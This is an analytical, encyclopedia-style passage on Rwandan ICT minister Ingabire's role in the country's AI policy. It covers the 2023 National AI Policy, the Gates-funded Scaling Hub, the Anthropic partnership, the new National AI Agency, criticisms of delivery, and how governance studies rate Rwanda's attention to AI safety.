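Rwanda's cabinet approved the National AI Policy in April 2023. The Ministry of ICT and Innovation (MINICT) wrote it with RURA, the utilities regulator. The German development agency GIZ, C4IR Rwanda and The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, supported them. *The National AI Policy*, the ministry's published summary, reports that more than 120 people took part in the consultations.

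The policy has six priority areas: skills, computing infrastructure, data, AI use by the state, AI use by private companies, and ethical guidelines. An implementation plan lists activities in each area over five financial years, starting in 2023/24, and gives most activities a lead institution. Ingabire led the ministry that co-wrote the policy and presented it to the public. As with other laws and plans from MINICT, there is no way to tell which ideas were hers.

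The drafters also recommended a Responsible AI Office inside MINICT, to open in the policy's first year. It would coordinate the institutions carrying out the plan, monitor and evaluate their progress, and represent Rwanda in international discussions. There is no sign that it opened on time. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks national AI policies, lists the office among the bodies responsible for the policy in its entry *The National AI Policy* (2025). But in December 2025 the entry still described the office's duties in the future tense and recorded that nobody had yet evaluated the policy.

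At the launch, Ingabire said that "70 per cent of the policy is focused on skills" and that this was "very intentional", as Nkurunziza (2026) reports in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency*. At least two opinion writers have repeated the figure, but the summary does not support it. Skills are one of the six areas and account for four of the 14 main recommendations. The plan lists 75 activities (the numbering stops at 73, but two numbers appear twice), of which 21, or 28%, are in the skills area. Some activities in other areas are also training, such as a programme for regulators and courses for procurement staff. Including these and a few doubtful cases, such as hackathons, brings the total to about 32, or 43%.

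She may have been referring to the budget, which the summary leaves out, or speaking loosely. The number is probably too high, but her general point is fair, since the skills area comes first and has more activities than any other.

### The Scaling Hub, the Kigali summit and Anthropic

Ingabire's part is clearest in the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. On 4 April 2025 she and Trevor Mundel, president of global health at the Gates Foundation, signed the memorandum that created it, with the foundation pledging up to US$7.5 million over three years, according to Sugira (2025), in *Rwanda signs $7.5m deal with Gates Foundation to launch AI hub*. C4IR Rwanda hosts the hub, which aims to bring AI applications that have already worked in tests into wide use, starting with health care, agriculture and education.

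By June 2026 the hub had raised about 25 billion Rwandan francs (roughly US$18 million) from the Gates Foundation and other partners, more than twice the first pledge. According to allAfrica, the projects include forecasting which medical supplies clinics will need, AI-assisted diagnosis in maternal health, and tools that assess what pupils have learned. These are sensible choices for a country short of specialists. The published figures show how much money was raised but not how many patients or pupils the projects have reached.

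Ingabire and Mundel signed at the first Global AI Summit on Africa, which drew more than 1,000 people to Kigali on 3–4 April 2025. Ingabire and President Kagame both spoke there. The main result was the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Nkurunziza writes that leaders of 54 countries endorsed it, but he misdates the summit by a year, so his count may also be wrong.

The declaration proposed an Africa AI Council and an Africa AI Fund of up to US$60 billion. Smart Africa unveiled the council later in 2025. The US$60 billion was a hoped-for total, 8,000 times what the Gates Foundation pledged to the hub at the same event. Ingabire represented the host country, but the declaration was a collective document and the fund depends on governments and investors she does not control.

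Rwanda has also signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. It expands a 2025 education partnership that gives teachers access to AI tools and trains public servants to use AI. Under the new agreement, government software developers also get Anthropic's tools, training and technical support. The company is to help the health sector with its plan to eliminate cervical cancer and its efforts against malaria and maternal and newborn deaths. The Government of Rwanda's announcement does not name the signatories but quotes Ingabire, who said the aim was AI that could work "at national scale" and fit local needs. It gives no budget or number of users, so the programme's size is hard to judge.

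### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026 a cabinet meeting chaired by Kagame approved the National AI Agency. Ingabire told The New Times that Rwanda was among the African countries best prepared for AI, thanks to its earlier work on policy, data rules, connectivity and skills, but that being ready did not amount to delivering. Several institutions were already doing useful AI work, in her account, but none of them was responsible for driving it nationwide.

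This is close to the reasoning behind the Responsible AI Office. The 2023 policy proposed that office, within the ministry, to coordinate the work. The agency gets a similar task with a wider mandate and its own executives. Its creation suggests that the earlier office was either never set up or too weak.

Ingabire says the agency has to solve five problems. Projects move too slowly from trial to use, and developers lack data in a form that AI systems can learn from. Rwanda also has too little computing power, has trouble attracting the right specialists, and needs more investment to build an AI industry. The agency is supposed to help government bodies choose the most useful applications and get them past the experimental stage. Companies and researchers could get expertise, partners and possibly shared equipment from it.

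She also insists that the agency will not replace C4IR Rwanda. She says the centre handles policy ideas, consultation and experiments with regulation, while the agency handles implementation, infrastructure, talent and commercial growth. The division is less clear in practice, because the centre already hosts the Scaling Hub, whose whole purpose is implementation, and the agency's mandate includes ethics, safety and support for governance. KT Press' *University of Rwanda Launches AI Degree Program* (2026) even describes the agency as coordinating AI policy and regulation. The two bodies could easily duplicate some of each other's work unless the government moves the hub or defines their duties more precisely.

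Kagame appointed three executives on 27 October 2026, according to allAfrica. Olivier Twagirayezu, the chief operations officer, had directed the Scaling Hub since 2025, after five years at Smart Africa. Jessica Ingabire, the chief delivery officer, has a master's degree in technology and policy from MIT and worked as an analyst in the president's office. She shares the minister's name, which is common in Rwanda. Robert Kayinamura became chief strategy and partnerships officer. The announcement named no chief executive. Twagirayezu's move should help the agency build on the hub's work. Because Kagame made the appointments, the agency is only partly the minister's own creation, though her ministry is responsible for getting it started.

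Some coverage went further and called the agency the first of its kind in Africa. The claim appears in the headline of Whitehead (2026), in *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency*, and in an opinion article by Carl Mabuka, who helps run a software company in Kigali. It is wrong as it stands, because Ethiopia's government founded an Artificial Intelligence Center in 2020 and later renamed it the Ethiopian Artificial Intelligence Institute. Rwanda's agency could be the first only under a narrow definition, such as a body that also promotes investment and commercial use. The first news report of the cabinet's decision made the safer claim that the agency was Rwanda's first institution dedicated to AI.

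Mabuka also calls the 2023 policy the first national AI policy in Africa. Mauritius had published an AI strategy in 2018 and Egypt in 2021, and *Empowering Africa* (2024) discusses both alongside Rwanda's.

The agency is separate from the Rwanda Institute of Computing, a teaching institution affiliated with the University of Rwanda that the cabinet approved on 24 July 2026. The institute, in Nyabihu District in western Rwanda, offers bachelor's degrees in AI and cybersecurity and was due to open in September 2026. According to allAfrica, its first two intakes are open only to graduates of the neighbouring Rwanda Coding Academy. The education ministry spoke for the project, so it is part of the government's record more than Ingabire's, although it serves the aim she stresses most.

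### What she thinks about AI

Ingabire's most consistent view is that Rwanda cannot produce solutions to local problems without its own people who understand how to build AI models and use AI tools. According to allAfrica, she said at the October 2026 meeting with young people that not all of this learning requires a return to formal education.

She also wants AI "shaped around Rwandan realities", rather than for Rwandans merely to adapt to it. The two views are connected, because somebody has to adapt a system made abroad to Kinyarwanda, the national language, and to local clinics and schools. The agreement with Anthropic fits this approach if Rwandan developers use the company's tools to build their own services. It fits less well if the government mostly buys finished products, because Rwanda would depend on a foreign supplier's prices and priorities.

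Ingabire argues for speed on economic grounds. She told The New Times that countries are competing fiercely for AI infrastructure, talent and investment, and that those which move early will get the new industries and well-paid jobs. This is plausible for data centres and engineers, which tend to go where others already are. It is less convincing for using AI, because a country that waits can often buy a better and cheaper tool and learn from others' mistakes. Iluobe and Selvan (2026) write in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* that choices about infrastructure and standards are hard to reverse. That is a reason to move early on rules as well as on investment.

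On 29 June 2026, Ingabire met Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, in Cairo to discuss cooperation on AI and digital skills, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda, Egypt Move to Strengthen Ai, Digital Tech Partnership* (2026).

### Engineers, computers and delivery

Mabuka's main criticism is that an agency cannot produce engineers. He once needed someone to fine-tune a language model for Kinyarwanda, which meant training a half-finished model further until it sounded natural to ordinary Rwandans. He could think of only two people in Kigali who could do it, and both were fully booked that year. He writes in allAfrica that people who learn such skills often leave or work remotely, because a company in Berlin can pay as much in a month as a local contract pays in a quarter.

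Two names on one manager's list are limited evidence, and Mabuka admits that his company would benefit from a larger pool of engineers. But he has tried to hire for this work, and Ingabire also counts talent among the five problems. The new computing institute is part of the government's response, but its first students are unlikely to graduate before 2029, and more training won't reduce the pay gap. More graduates will stay only if there are good jobs for them in Rwanda, so the agency's work on investment matters at least as much for talent as its work on skills.

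Start-ups complain more about equipment and data. Jean Marc Ntirushwa's company, Circuit Notion, developed Incuti AI, a language model meant to digitise handwritten text for Kinyarwanda speakers. He told allAfrica that institutions often refuse him access to paper records they consider confidential, and that Rwanda urgently needs domestic data centres and more funding. Samuel Mizero, who founded the coding start-up UMVA AI, wants the agency to press for cheaper electricity.

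Esther Kunda, the ministry's director general for innovation and emerging technologies, accepts much of this. She says the agency will arrange shared computing capacity, so that each small company does not have to buy its own, and will connect start-ups with public institutions that have problems to solve. Public contracts could give young companies their first customers. The agency is not supposed to build everything itself and compete with start-ups. Kunda's published reply is less specific about Ntirushwa's records. Some may be confidential for good reasons, including the privacy law that her ministry counts among its achievements, so he needs clear rules on which records he can use.

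The 2023 policy already described access to computing power as a challenge for start-ups and most data as inaccessible, and it promised remedies for both. Companies were still raising the same complaints in August 2026, more than three years later, which supports Ingabire's own view that Rwanda has been better at preparing than at delivering.

In the editorial *Rwanda's AI Agency Is Timely, but Delivery Will Matter Most* (allAfrica, 2026), The New Times welcomed the agency but warned that founding an institution is often easier than making it work. The newspaper feared more bureaucracy and duplicated effort, and asked for clear mandates, measurable goals and enough money. Ingabire answers that the agency can start quickly because it will use what C4IR Rwanda and other institutions have already built. That plan is reasonable, but an agency meant to end fragmentation is also one more institution.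 In late June, Mabuka noted that the agency had no published budget, timeline or staffing, and it got its executives four months later.

### Attention to safety

Ingabire has said much less in public about the dangers of AI than about its benefits. In 2023 she said Rwanda wanted to be Africa's leading place for developing "trustworthy AI technologies", according to the World Economic Forum, but she did not explain there what would make a system trustworthy. When she discussed the agency in 2026, ethics and safety were among its duties, but the threat she described was falling behind. She made these short remarks to promote new projects and may well have said more elsewhere, so they are a poor guide to how seriously she takes the risks.

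The AI policy her ministry co-wrote calls for "ethical and safety precautions" so that AI does not harm citizens. It also includes plans for a network of AI ethics officers in government, places where developers can test new systems under supervision, and an update of the ethical guidelines every three years.

Two papers on African AI governance rate Rwanda fairly well on this. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked for evidence of government frameworks, government actions and work by outside groups in 138 countries. The data cover November 2021 to November 2023. Only 11 of the 41 African countries in the index had any evidence of work on safety, accuracy and reliability, and only Kenya had all three kinds. Segun and colleagues also name Rwanda, Ghana and Morocco as notable, but they give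 Rwanda no score and base their view on the wording of its National AI Policy. They also find that the Kigali summit's declaration said little about AI safety.

Iluobe and Selvan collected 35 speeches, press releases and other official statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the AI strategies of 13 countries and the African Union. They read each document in full and rated it by hand, because there were too few texts for a reliable computer analysis. Rwanda's policy gets "Med-High" for its attention to safety, the same as Kenya's, Ghana's and Ethiopia's. Nigeria and Morocco rate higher, while six countries, including Egypt and Senegal, rate "Low". Rwanda's public statements get only "Medium". Iluobe and Selvan class Rwanda as a "Strategic Balancer", meaning its leaders combine strong ambitions for development with some real discussion of risk.

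The gap between the two ratings is small but fits what Ingabire has said. One likely reason is that specialists in AI governance helped to write the policy, whereas ministers usually speak about AI to attract partners and investors. The ratings depend on two readers' judgement. A country could also score well without ever testing a system for safety because, as Iluobe and Selvan stress, the ratings measure how governments present AI, not what they do.

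The paper also separates near-term harms, such as disinformation, biased systems and misuse of private data, from longer-term dangers. These include a few companies or states gaining too much power through AI, and advanced systems pursuing goals that harm people. African governments mostly discuss the near-term harms, and Iluobe and Selvan find that the longer-term dangers are largely absent from the documents they studied. This is true of the whole sample, including Rwanda, whose "Med-High" rating mainly reflects attention to near-term harms.

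Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, argues in an opinion article, allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), that Rwanda was right to train people before writing laws, because regulators cannot judge systems they do not understand. But Rwanda still has no binding law specifically on AI. Dealers already sell cars equipped with self-driving functions that Rwanda has not certified, and he says the law is unclear about who would be liable if somebody switched them on and caused a crash. He wants an AI act that requires both developers and users of high-risk systems to keep assessing the dangers, and gives the new agency power to enforce it.

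Rwanda's privacy law offers some legal protection because it applies to AI systems that handle personal data, but it would be of little use to a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The agency's mandate covers safety, but its power to force companies to comply is unclear, and none of the three posts that Kagame filled in October is specifically for safety or ethics.
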